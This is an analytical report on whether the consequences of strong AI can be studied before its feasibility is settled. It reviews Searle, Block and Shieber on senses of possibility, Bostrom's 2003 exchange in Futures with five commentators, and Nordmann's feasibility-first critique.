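# Whether the consequences of strong AI can be assessed before experts agree that it is possible

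## What "strong AI", "possible" and "assess" mean in this dispute

Strong AI is an older name for a machine that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work, now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers have long disagreed about whether anyone can build one. There is also disagreement about whether it makes sense to study what such a machine would do to the world while experts are still divided. Some argue that we should first find out whether it can be built, while others argue that we should think about the consequences because it might be.

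How far the two sentences conflict depends on what "can be done" and "think about it" mean. If "can be done" means only that the idea contains no contradiction, people can find out quickly, and following the first sentence would cause no real delay. If it means "can be done by 2040", nobody may know for certain before 2040, and following the first sentence would mean waiting until strong AI is built or the date passes. "Think about it" could mean writing a philosophy paper or drawing up a government budget, and a person could sensibly demand strong evidence before the budget but none before the paper.

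### Strong AI

The phrase "strong AI" comes from the philosopher John Searle. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) defines it as the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" that literally understands things, and that its program also explains how people understand them. By contrast, Searle had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind.

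Searle argues against the strong view by imagining himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to pass out answers. In time he gets so good at this that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that, since he is doing just what a computer does, running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

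Philosophers have argued about this ever since, but the story's assumption that the room answers as well as a native speaker matters more here. Searle objects that the room produces these answers without understanding them, so even if he is right, he has given no reason to think that a machine cannot perform as well. He also didn't deny that machines can think, since he considered brains to be machines that do.

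People still mix up the two questions, Searle among them. In a 2014 review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, quoted in Hibbard (2014), *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, he dismissed the danger of computers rising up to kill us because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He anticipated the reply that behaviour is all that matters. He accepted this for flying an aeroplane, but argued that a machine with malicious motives has to have real ones. This seems to settle less than he wanted, because a machine that reliably picks harmful actions does the harm with or without malice, and whether a machine could do that is a question about performance.

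Most computer scientists think of strong AI in terms of performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions and case studies of AGI and concluded that such a system need not be conscious, because the standard is what it can do, not how it does it. Definitions still differ on what it must do, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) collects several. OpenAI's charter refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, wanted a machine that could walk into an average American home and make coffee, which would require a body.

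A more recent attempt, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), uses an educated person as the standard. It splits human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, and adapts psychologists' tests to score machines on them. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent, with zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that the score does not directly predict automation. A machine might take over a large share of paid work and still fail the memory tests, or pass every test and be too expensive to use.

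Some people also think the whole family of definitions is confused. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is not a fixed standard, because people differ enormously and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them with a machine. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition isn't general to begin with. Both objections have force in borderline cases, which is where people argued in 2026 over whether AGI had already arrived, but they have much less force for a machine well past the borderline. A system that outdid nearly everyone at nearly every desk job would count as strong AI under any performance definition that doesn't require a body, and its consequences would be large whatever it was called. The term "strong AI", when unqualified, is best kept for a machine that matches or exceeds human performance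 across most intellectual tasks.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most brilliant people at almost everything, from doing creative science to making wise decisions and handling other people. He left open whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are worse than a single person at many others, such as holding a conversation. Someone could accept that machines will equal people but doubt that they will go far beyond them. The distinction matters because Bostrom's 2003 article in the journal *Futures*, which set off the exchange that began this dispute in futures studies, concerned machines that surpass people.

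### Possible

*Varieties of Modality* (2012), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares two true sentences to show that "can" has different senses. "Nothing can travel faster than light" is true because of a law of nature, while "one cannot get from London to New York in less than one hour" is true only because nobody has built a fast enough plane. "Possible" has at least four senses in the dispute over strong AI, and a single example of a machine is enough to distinguish them.

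*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block 1981) describes a machine designed to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to say which is which. Block imagines programmers writing out every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one party's replies all make sense, and storing the list in the machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and types the fourth. It does nothing else. Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though its replies would be sensible whatever the judge typed.

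A program that passes an hour-long typed Turing test is logically possible, meaning consistent with the laws of logic. Only finitely many English conversations can be typed in an hour, so a table of the right replies would be enormous but finite. Aaronson (2011) concludes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that any fundamental obstacle to a computer passing the test must lie outside the theory of what is computable, since such a table can exist in principle. This refutes the claim that no program could behave like a person even in principle, but it brings nobody closer to having such a program.

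Physical possibility asks whether the laws of nature allow the thing. Block did the first sum himself. He supposed that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words (an arbitrary figure, he admitted) and that an hour's test takes about a hundred of them. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. It didn't trouble him, because his argument needed only logical possibility. It did trouble the computer scientist Stuart Shieber. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a test such a table could survive. Speech carries about 16.7 bits of information a second (200 words a minute at 5 bits a word), so there are roughly 2<sup>16.7*t*</sup> possible conversations lasting *t* seconds. A ball of radius *r* filled with memory holds *αr*³ bits, where *α* depends on how densely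 matter can store information. Allowing a single bit for each conversation, which is generous, the longest test the table can pass is

*t* = log₂(*αr*³) / 16.7 seconds.

For *α*, Shieber assumed one bit in every cube with sides of about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres, which he called a gross overestimate. A table the size of the universe could then handle a test of 36.6 seconds. But the right entry also has to reach the judge before the test ends, and no signal travels faster than light, so the limit falls to about 27 seconds. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the table's size, so a universe ten times older, and so ten times wider, would add just six tenths of a second. Block had noted that physics had not excluded infinitely divisible matter, which would allow unlimited storage. Without such matter, a table for an hour-long test is logically possible but physically impossible.

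Shorter tables illustrate the other two senses. By Shieber's formula, a two-second table needs about 10<sup>10</sup> bits, a little over a gigabyte, and would fit on a phone. Each further second multiplies the requirement by about a hundred thousand. A ball of memory a mile in radius, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre, could hold a table for 5.6 seconds. No law of nature forbids that ball, but it is far beyond anything industry could make, so it is physically possible but not technically possible. Whether someone could build it by 2040 is a separate question, which depends on what storage costs by then, who has the money and whether anybody wants such a machine. Bostrom made the general point in 1998 that a study of physical feasibility shows at best what will happen if people want it to happen, and doesn't show when. His own prediction that superhuman AI would come in the first third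 of this century had to rely on trends in chip speeds, estimates of the brain's computing power and guesses about progress in neuroscience.

Nobody proposes to build strong AI as a table, but a compact program might be able to do the same job. Aaronson thinks a sceptic should argue that any program able to pass the test needs resources that grow exponentially with the test's length, so that a giant table is about the best one can do. He saw no compelling evidence for this claim and little hope of proving it if it were true. He also reports a variant from the mathematician Gil Kalai, in which a compact program may exist but finding it would take exponential effort. Strong AI would then be physically possible, but engineers would never be able to build it.

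People who argue that strong AI is impossible often show this in one of these senses but claim it in another. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, criticizes Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* for this. Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI cannot succeed because nobody can perfectly model the human brain and mind. Rapaport answers that they have shown at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, which does not establish that it will never be possible.

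The "might" in "it might be done" usually has a fifth meaning, that the speaker's evidence doesn't rule the thing out. Philosophers call this epistemic possibility. It varies from person to person because it depends on what each person knows, and it can apply to things that could never have been. Before the relevant chemistry was known, people had no grounds for ruling out that gold has atomic number 78, though many philosophers hold that nothing with that number could be gold. So "strong AI might be possible" can be correct even if strong AI is impossible. It is a weak claim, and whether anything practical follows from it is one of the main things in dispute.

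### Assess

Assessing strong AI can mean forecasting whether and when somebody will build it, working out what would follow if somebody did, or deciding what to do now. Forecasting consists mostly of judging feasibility, so people who tell forecasters to settle feasibility first are asking for work that forecasting already includes.

Working out consequences is different. People can argue about whether wages for office work would fall if a machine could do most of it for a dollar an hour, without believing that such a machine will ever exist. But the consequences depend on the kind of machine. One that passes for a person by using Block's table would be a one-off that competes with nobody for work. If it used a compact program instead, its owner could run copies of it, and those could compete with workers. A person tracing consequences therefore has to say a good deal about what kind of machine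 it is, how cheap it is and how many there are, but can leave open how likely it is.

A decision about what to do now falls somewhere in between. It requires some estimate, perhaps a very rough one, of how likely strong AI is, to consider alongside what preparing costs and what it might save. A conditional claim about consequences is not enough, because if strong AI were certainly impossible, money spent preparing for it would be wasted however sound the reasoning. But the decision rarely requires settling whether strong AI is possible, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn.

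### Consensus

Those who want to wait until experts agree need to define agreement. Requiring unanimity would let one dissenter block it. A large majority is the more usual standard, and a reasonable one if its members have the same question in mind. Nine in ten researchers might say that human-level AI is possible, but if some were thinking of OpenAI's tireless worker and others of an educated adult with a good memory, they would not be agreeing on the same claim.

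Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that more research will clear up this kind of confusion. They argue that "intelligence" both describes behaviour and praises it, so people with different values will keep disagreeing about what counts as intelligence, and likewise about what counts as AGI. They are probably right about the word, but this disagreement does limited harm because people can adopt a definition for the sake of an argument without liking it. Whether a machine could meet OpenAI's definition is a factual question even for someone who thinks OpenAI values the wrong kinds of work.

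Experts can also agree on how to settle a question while disagreeing about the answer. Mathematicians have not proved that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check), but they know what a proof would be and would accept one. Experts have no such firm standard for strong AI. Aaronson describes one proposed test. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that their own rules of reasoning are consistent, and that no computer can do this. Critics replied that a programmer could easily make a computer say it believes a system is consistent and answer follow-up questions about why. Defenders of the test then had to say that such answers wouldn't reflect true understanding, so the test no longer measured what machines can do.

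An expert's hunch may be excellent, but nobody else can inspect it. A discipline differs from a collection of experts in that it puts the reasoning where others can attack and repair it. Shieber first put the limit on memorizing machines at under a minute, using an estimate that depended on the age of the universe. He later found a way to drop that assumption and published the calculation for anyone to check. He and Block still disagree about whether a memorizing machine's table discredits the Turing test, but anyone can see the reason, which a poll would not record. Block thinks a logically possible machine is enough to refute the test, while Shieber thinks the machine has to be one that could exist.

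## The 2003 exchange in futures studies over Bostrom's argument

In 2003 the journal *Futures* printed a six-page article by Bostrom on why people should think seriously about strong AI, along with commentaries by five other writers. His reply followed in the next issue. Futures studies tries to work out what the coming decades could be like, and its readers mostly want to know what to get ready for. The field therefore has less use than philosophy does for machines like Block's table, which nobody will ever build but which philosophers can learn from arguing about.

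### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, argued from two premises to a conclusion:

1. Nobody has good grounds for dismissing the possibility that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within fifty years.
2. Such machines would have very large consequences for almost every issue that people will face this century.
3. The possibility therefore deserves serious attention.

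He wrote this in 1999, so the fifty years end at about 2050. He conceded that AI researchers had a long record of broken promises and that perhaps nobody would ever build real artificial intelligence, because the problem might be too hard for human brains. But he thought that assuming strong AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. A description of the world of 2050 that leaves out such machines is also a prediction, and it could be false. This was a good point to make to futurists, because any description they give of 2050 has to either include the machines or omit them. The feasibility-first view treats omitting them as the neutral choice, but Bostrom denied that any choice was neutral.

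To support his first premise, Bostrom divided the problem into hardware, input and output, and software. He measured hardware in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Typical estimates of the brain's processing power ranged from 100 million to 100 billion MIPS. A good personal computer at the time ran at about a thousand and the best supercomputer at about 10 million, but IBM was working on a machine called Blue Gene that would exceed a billion around 2005. Reaching the highest estimate for the brain would then take a hundredfold increase, or between six and seven doublings. Bostrom assumed one doubling every two years, so the best supercomputer would reach that level before 2019.

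Bostrom added that the exact numbers didn't matter much, and the arithmetic supports this. The highest estimate for the brain is a thousand times the lowest, but computers that double in power every two years would become a thousand times faster in twenty years. Even if the highest estimate were a thousand times too low, they would catch up in the late 2030s. These dates assume that the doubling continues, and Bostrom acknowledged that it was an observed regularity that could stop at any time.

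Bostrom called input and output "trivial", since engineers already had cameras, speakers and robotic arms, and considered software the hard part. He argued that human brains show the problem can be solved in principle, so one way to solve it is to copy them. Neuroscientists might learn enough about the brain's basic learning processes and overall layout for programmers to imitate them. The resulting machine would have a toddler's ability to learn, and people would then have to educate it. Alternatively, tiny machines might take a frozen brain apart and record every neuron and connection, so that a computer could simulate that particular brain without anyone understanding how it thinks. He also allowed that there might be faster ways nobody had thought of.

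Most of the uncertainty is about the software. If the hardware is almost sure to arrive and input and output are easy, then the chance of strong AI by 2050 is roughly the chance that somebody works out the software by then. Bostrom said he couldn't analyse this rigorously, and neither could those who were confident it would take far longer. So his detailed hardware figures removed one reason for thinking strong AI impossible by 2050, but did little to show how likely it was.

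Bostrom supported his second premise with four predictions. Because an artificial mind is a program, copying it would cost almost nothing beyond the hardware to run the copies. Superhuman machines would soon follow human-level ones. If speeds kept doubling every two years, machines would think 128 times as fast as people fourteen years after reaching human level. Such machines would speed up research in every other field, and they could make their own plans, so economists might come to count them as labour rather than capital.

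A machine that thinks a hundred times faster than a person could do a year's work in under four days, though it would not necessarily think better. Bostrom was less sure about improvement beyond that. Machines that design better machines might improve at a runaway pace, or the easy gains might run out, and he saw no clear way to predict which. The philosopher David Chalmers later gave a much more detailed argument for the step from human-level to superhuman machines.

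### The five commentaries

In his reply to the commentators, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom restated his first premise as the claim that people should give a "substantial probability" to machines outsmarting humans within fifty years. This is stronger than the article's claim that there are no grounds for dismissing the possibility. Someone holding a sealed envelope, for example, has no grounds for dismissing the idea that it contains a cheque, but also has no grounds for thinking it likely.

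This report also relies on the reply for what the commentators said in 2003, so their opponent chose the passages. The index of the Koninklijke Bibliotheek, the Dutch national library, lists the commentaries at four to eight pages each, so they probably contained more than the few sentences he answered.

#### Jenkins

Anne Jenkins, whom Bostrom calls Ellen, agreed that strong AI deserved serious attention, but thought he had overstated its chances. She accused him of mistaking progress on the field's immediate goals for progress on its most ambitious ones, and noted that many AI researchers doubted that fully autonomous and conscious AI was possible. In their literature survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) also describe her as finding AGI a real concern, although she thought a machine would act against people only if somebody programmed it to value itself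 above them. Her position is therefore hard to use in support of the feasibility-first view, since she doubted Bostrom's forecast but still wanted people to study the subject.

Bostrom answered that the researchers' doubts were "not inconsistent" with a substantial probability, especially as many other researchers believed strong AI was possible. He was right about the logic. Suppose six out of ten researchers put the chance of strong AI by 2050 at 2 percent, and the other four put it at 50 percent. Most of them doubt it will arrive by then, but someone who trusted them all equally would average their estimates and get about 21 percent.

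But being consistent with the researchers' doubts shows little. A substantial probability of strong AI would be consistent even with every researcher doubting it, since they might all be wrong. How far their doubts should lower the probability depends on how many researchers have doubts and how strong those doubts are. If nine researchers in ten say 2 percent and one says 50, the average is below 7 percent. In the passages that Bostrom discussed, neither he nor Jenkins gave any numbers, so the exchange doesn't show which case was closer to the truth.

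Some of the doubt Jenkins reported among researchers may have been unrelated to Bostrom's premise. She mentioned conscious AI, but Bostrom's article had made no claim about consciousness. A researcher who agreed with Searle about understanding could still expect programs to outperform people.

Sotala and Yampolskiy give a reason to discount the doubters further. They argue that AI experts disagree so much about when AGI will arrive that expertise doesn't seem to help in predicting it, so nobody should be very confident that it is near or that it isn't. They note that forecasters improve with quick feedback, which people predicting decades ahead don't get. Their conclusion may go too far, since disagreement shows that some experts are wrong but not that all of them are guessing. Even if it is correct, it supports only the article's modest premise that nobody can dismiss strong AI. It doesn't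 support a substantial probability, because it discounts the believers as much as the doubters, including the leading researchers Bostrom cited when introducing his case, who had predicted intelligent machines within fifty years in recent books and articles.

Bostrom's answer to Jenkins defends the weaker premise in his article but not the stronger one in his reply, which depends on his claims about hardware and brains. The weaker premise supports his conclusion only if a possibility deserves attention whenever nobody can rule it out and the stakes are high enough. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann later attacked that assumption.

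Jenkins's other main objection was to the claim that input and output are trivial, which she called Bostrom's most astounding. She thought it equated a camera feed with human experience, which is shaped by culture and emotion. Bostrom replied that people with severe sensory or motor disabilities can develop normal intelligence even though they receive far less information than a computer can. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, went on to write books, but she had a human brain. Such cases are good evidence about people, and they suggest that a close copy of a brain could also manage with little input. They are much weaker evidence about a program built in some other way.

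#### Fuller

Steve Fuller, a sociologist, accepted that intelligent machines might well arrive within fifty years but doubted that they would matter as much as Bostrom claimed. He thought that knowledge shapes history when it is available to a critical mass of reasonably well-off people, not just a small elite. He would take Bostrom's concerns more seriously if there were reason to think that ordinary middle-class people around the world would have superhuman computers.

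Bostrom replied that AI programs would be cheap to copy and might therefore spread quickly. He also argued that a few of them in a few hands could have large effects, for instance by designing molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that build products atom by atom and can copy themselves. The point about copying is good, but the one about assemblers is weaker because it answers a doubt about one unbuilt technology by bringing in another. Nuclear weapons would have been a better example, since they changed world politics even though only a handful of governments have them. Fuller's condition is also an odd reason not to study strong AI, because who would have access to it is one of the main questions a study of its consequences would have to answer.

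Fuller also doubted that computers using familiar methods could solve genuinely new problems. Bostrom answered that a machine modelled on the brain would be at least as good at this as people are, because it could use every method they use.

Fuller returned to Bostrom's work in a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He complained that Bostrom treated risk only as a threat and badly underestimated how well people adapt. He preferred the approach of Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, who imagined that some catastrophes had already happened and redesigned society so that it could carry on. Kahn's method involves thinking hard about things that may never happen, so by then Fuller seems to have disagreed with Bostrom more about how to think about superintelligence than about whether to do so.

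#### Ravetz

Jerry Ravetz, a philosopher of science, thought that anyone who knew how often computer systems malfunction would soon give up "fantasies" about ever smarter machines. Bostrom understood him to mean that software becomes so bulky and full of errors that faster computers bring no overall gain. He replied that this was at most a problem for classical AI, in which programmers write the rules and one mistake can stop the whole program. He argued that brains work quite reliably despite having unreliable parts, and that a machine modelled on them could do the same.

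This is a fair answer to the claim that complexity will stop progress altogether. It doesn't show that such a machine would be trustworthy, since a system that tolerates faults can keep running while giving wrong answers. Ravetz also called Bostrom's essay a useful warning of what to start expecting, "so that the lines of struggle can be outlined without further delay". Bostrom was wary of this because he thought people understood too little about the consequences to start taking sides.

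Bostrom noted that Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had been making a similar case. But Lanier's main complaint in *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, was that people who believed in a coming age of intelligent machines put up with bad software now for the sake of a fantasy world that might never appear. If he was right, taking strong AI seriously does harm even if it never arrives. Bostrom's reply about brains doesn't address that objection.

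#### Molitor and Kapoor

Graham Molitor seemed to accept all of Bostrom's main claims. He pointed out that faster supercomputers now existed than the one in the article, and Bostrom replied that computing power had kept growing since 1999, as predicted.

Rakesh Kapoor didn't dispute the premises either. He thought strong AI was undesirable, called AI "value-less and soul-less", and asked whether it would help with war, climate change or the poverty of the 1.2 billion people living on less than a dollar a day. Bostrom replied that a technology shouldn't have to solve all of these problems to be worth having, and that even slight help with one of them could be hugely valuable. He agreed that strong AI carried considerable risks, but said it might reduce other risks and that trying to slow it down might not make it safer.

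This is a convincing answer to the demand that AI fix everything, but Kapoor could have made a more serious objection. Two years earlier, in the same journal, *Future as fantasy* (Kapoor, 2001) had argued that futures studies was dominated by Western perspectives and the concerns of the rich and of corporations. If futurists can study only so many things, time spent on intelligent machines is taken from something else, and Bostrom never said how much "serious attention" he was asking for. A few researchers and an issue of a journal would cost the poor very little, but a large shift of public money would have to be compared with other uses, which his article didn't attempt. Still, Kapoor's dislike of strong AI is no reason to ignore it, because someone who expects a technology to do harm has more reason than most to study it before it arrives.

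### The forecast in 2026

Bostrom's hardware forecast held up well. Blue Gene itself fell short, reaching about 280 trillion calculations per second in 2005, when he had expected more than a quadrillion. But in June 2018 the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee reached 122 quadrillion. If each calculation counts as one instruction, which is only roughly right, that is 122 billion MIPS, just above the highest estimate for the brain and by the date he gave.

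Bostrom's forecast that input and output would be "trivial" was right for desk work. People had written down much of the culture that Jenkins thought a camera couldn't supply, and it reached machines as text. For physical work the forecast was too strong, since robots have lagged well behind programs that write.

Companies built today's leading AI systems by training very large artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, which is neither of the routes Bostrom described. Nobody has taken a human brain apart and simulated it, and the companies didn't wait for neuroscientists to explain how the brain learns. Bostrom was partly right, since these networks were loosely inspired by the brain and learn from examples, as he expected, whereas classical AI followed hand-written rules. But engineers chose the training methods because they worked, whether or not brains use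 anything similar.

People were already arguing over whether AGI had arrived with more than twenty years of Bostrom's fifty-year period left. Dismissing the possibility in 1999 would have been a mistake. This supports Bostrom's premise, which was only that nobody knew enough to rule strong AI out. It doesn't prove that his reasoning was good, because a forecast can come true by luck and he had no strong evidence about software.

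That premise did not depend on copying the brain. If there are several possible routes to strong AI, the chance that at least one succeeds can't be lower than the chance that any particular one does, so Bostrom needed the brain only as an example of a route that nobody could exclude. He later relied on it less. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for *Futures*, reports that the book treats brain simulation as one path among several. Two of the predicted consequences, cheap copying and rising speed, apply to any program, however it was made.

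Some of Bostrom's replies assumed that the machines would work like brains, though. He told Fuller that they would handle new problems because they would think as people do, and told Ravetz that they would tolerate errors because brains do. Neither argument applies to a network trained on text. Such a network may have both abilities, but people have to test it to find out.

Brundage thought that Bostrom's book had refuted the "null hypothesis" that people could go on ignoring superintelligence. He also complained that newspaper critics missed the point when they kept citing the limits of current AI, because the case for starting research early allowed that highly intelligent machines might be decades away. By the time Richard Slaughter's *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma* (2024) appeared, also in *Futures*, ChatGPT was in wide use and its effects were no longer hypothetical.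 Slaughter wrote about how far technology should be allowed to shape the future, which is closer to Kapoor's worry than to Jenkins's.

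## The case for settling feasibility first

Four years after the exchange in *Futures*, Alfred Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) attacked the assumption that a possibility deserves study whenever the stakes are high and nobody can rule it out. Nordmann wrote mainly about nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the atomic scale, and about hopes of using it to enhance human bodies and minds. But he also discussed autonomous machines, and he quoted Bostrom on AI as an example of the reasoning he opposed.

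Nordmann asked people to consider feasibility before consequences. He didn't claim that strong AI was impossible or ask anyone to wait until every expert agreed. The editors of a British collection on human enhancement had recommended, among other things, that the public get involved early and that schools pay attention to performance-enhancing drugs. He thought their first recommendation should have been to find out what new capabilities people might actually have to deal with. This is the most reasonable version of the feasibility-first view. Investors follow the same order when they expect an inventor to give some reason to think an invention could work before they discuss how to share the profits.

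### The disappearing "if"

The first of his arguments concerns sentences that say "if this technology arrives, we will face that problem". He called the mistake that people make with them "foreshortening the conditional". The argument runs:

1. A sentence of this kind can be true however unlikely the technology is.
2. People often start from such a sentence and end by demanding attention or action now.
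3. That demand makes sense only if there is some reason to expect the technology.
4. The sentence gives no such reason, so people who rely on it alone have dropped the "if" without justification.

Nordmann's clearest example is about ageing. If people could stop it, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. That question then turns into an accusation that anyone who doubts the research will succeed is complicit in murder. He found the same pattern in a proposal from the futurologist Ian Pearson and others that if machine intelligence leads to machines that increasingly act for themselves, we need to adjust criminal codes to hold them responsible. The condition is a guess about engineering, but the conclusion sounds like something legislators should take up now.

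Graphs of exponential growth make the "if" especially easy to forget. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words on a screen by concentrating. Patients had managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020 at a similar rate of progress. Two measurements can't support that date, because they can't show whether the growth is exponential or linear. Fast speech is roughly a thousand letters a minute. If the devices became twenty times faster every four years, patients would reach that speed in about 2013, but if the speed rose by the same amount each year, they would need more than eight hundred years.

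Implants did become much faster. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, reported that implants let people who had lost the ability to speak produce 62 and 78 words a minute. The optimists were more accurate about speed than their evidence justified. But Nordmann had also argued that no existing trend led from controlling a device to communicating thoughts directly, and these implants decode a patient's attempts to move the muscles used for speech.

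The best reply to the argument about foreshortening is that it is an objection to careless reasoning, which careful people can avoid. Its proponent called the full conditional about ageing "true and perfectly legitimate". It can also be reasonable to demand action now without treating the technology as inevitable. An architect puts a fire escape on a hotel because a fire is likely enough to matter and nobody will have time to build the escape once it starts. So the third premise is right that people need some reason, but that reason can fall far short of showing that the technology will arrive. The architect's second reason gives little support to Pearson's proposal, because a legislature could probably rewrite its criminal code after such machines appeared.

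### Who has to prove what

Nordmann also objected to Bostrom's claim that assuming strong AI to be impossible is no more warranted than assuming the opposite, which Bostrom had repeated in a 2006 essay. He thought it put the burden of proof on the wrong people:

1. Anyone who wants the public to prepare for something owes the public evidence that it is real.
2. Bostrom's evidence is that nobody can be sure strong AI is impossible.
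3. The same is true of countless things that nobody should prepare for.
4. Bostrom has therefore given the public no reason to prepare.

He compared this to the creationist argument that biologists should accept creationism as just another unproven theory because they can't offer absolute proof of evolution. He also accused Bostrom of concluding from a lack of certainty that the two outcomes were equally probable.

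The accusation about probability is unfair. Calling two assumptions equally unwarranted means that nobody has good grounds for either, which leaves open how likely each one is. Bostrom had also given evidence elsewhere, about computer speeds and about the brain as a working example, so the second premise fits one sentence of his better than his whole case. But the third premise is correct. If being unable to rule something out were enough reason to prepare for it, people would have to prepare for everything they could imagine.

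A better answer is Bostrom's point that a forecast that leaves out strong AI is also a prediction. A burden of proof suits a court because the court has a default verdict when the evidence is insufficient, but planners have no such default. Both sides should therefore give reasons, though people who want new laws or public money may need better ones because they are asking others to give something up.

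### Global warming as the model

Nordmann thought that the public had handled global warming properly. When people heard that the Netherlands would be under water within decades if the trend continued, they asked whether the trend was real, whether it would continue and whether anyone could stop it, rather than debating the ethics of life under water. Once they were convinced of the danger, they started looking for remedies, and they never had to assume a scientific breakthrough along the way.

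In practice, researchers worked out the consequences of warming while others were still establishing that people were causing it. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change began work in 1988, it had one group on the science, one on the impacts and one on possible responses. Its first report, in 1990, said that scientists were unlikely to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. The basic physics was already known, however, since scientists had understood since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat. Governments have since begun to consider what happens when countries lose land to the sea. In 2023 Australia agreed in a treaty that Tuvalu would remain a state whatever rising seas did to its land.

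The equivalent evidence for strong AI would be a measured trend towards it, an explanation of why the trend should continue, and some assurance that it doesn't depend on a breakthrough. Systems from 2025 and 2026 provide the trend. On the AGI test by Hendrycks and his co-authors, GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 had about two years earlier. Nobody had comparable measurements of real machines in 2007. If the score kept rising by the same number of points each year, it would reach 100 percent before 2030.

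But that line is also based on two measurements, and GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories makes it misleading. That ability counts for a tenth of the score, so a machine without it could score 90 at most. To score higher, engineers would have to make progress on an ability where the test has so far recorded none, and that might take the sort of breakthrough that the climate case didn't need.

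The explanation for AI progress is also weaker than the one for global warming. Carbon dioxide traps heat whatever people believe about it. AI systems have improved largely because companies keep paying for more computing power, more data and better training methods, and progress would slow if the money stopped. Nordmann similarly thought that Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips get more powerful at a regular pace, had come true partly because the computer industry used it as a roadmap.

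Still, Nordmann asked only that a trend be "real or at least highly plausible", which is much less than proof or expert consensus. Strong AI now meets that standard, since by 2026 people were arguing about whether AGI had already arrived. It also passes a quicker test he proposed, which was whether an extrapolation underwrites research that somebody is currently funding. OpenAI's charter describes the kind of machine the company is trying to build. Nordmann would have people question the company's vision without imagining the world that would follow, but this is hard to do. Anyone assessing a plan to build machines that outperform people at most paid work will soon want to know how those machines would affect people.

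### Judging a changed world

Nordmann's third argument would apply even to a technology that was certain to arrive:

1. To judge whether a future is good, people need a standard.
2. The technologies in question would change people, and their standards with them.
3. Every standard that people have now fails when they apply it to such a future.
4. So they can't judge that future, and should judge the promises that others are making to them today.

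For the third premise, he considered four standards. People might measure the future against a fixed human nature, but history suggests there isn't one. They might measure it against the present way of life, but the question assumes this will be gone. They might decide what is good for their descendants, but that is paternalistic. Or they might leave the matter to whoever is alive at the time, which means not judging at all. He added that nobody can say what it would mean to improve human beings as whole persons. Having more people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King sounds like an improvement, but he wondered whether a crowd of them would start beating one another up. Enthusiasts therefore compare one trait at a time, as engineers do with products, and ask for people who live longer or jump further.

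This is a serious difficulty for human enhancement, but strong AI in the performance sense needn't change people. Someone who loses her job to a program in 2035 will want an income for much the same reasons as she would today, and a dictator with a police force of tireless machines would be frightening by standards people already hold. The argument is stronger for distant possibilities, such as a society in which most minds are copies of a few programs, because few people have a settled idea of what would be good for such a society.

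The third premise also rules out paternalism too quickly. People who write constitutions or bury nuclear waste decide for descendants they can't consult, and nobody thinks they would decide better without imagining those descendants. Nordmann himself accepted that people may have to evaluate other cultures and imagined futures, as long as they remember that others may not share their values. Most of the work of assessing strong AI can be done under that condition.

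### Roache's defence of speculation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. *Speculative Ethics*, by King, Whitaker and Jones, sets out her case before objecting to it. Roache argued that some speculative possibilities could do great harm or great good, and that people need ethical analysis to work out which to avoid and which to pursue. Ethicists should therefore consider future possibilities as well as present problems. Otherwise scientists would develop new technologies without moral guidance, and ethicists could only deal with the results. Her examples included carbon capture, which somebody had to imagine and think worth having before anyone could develop it.

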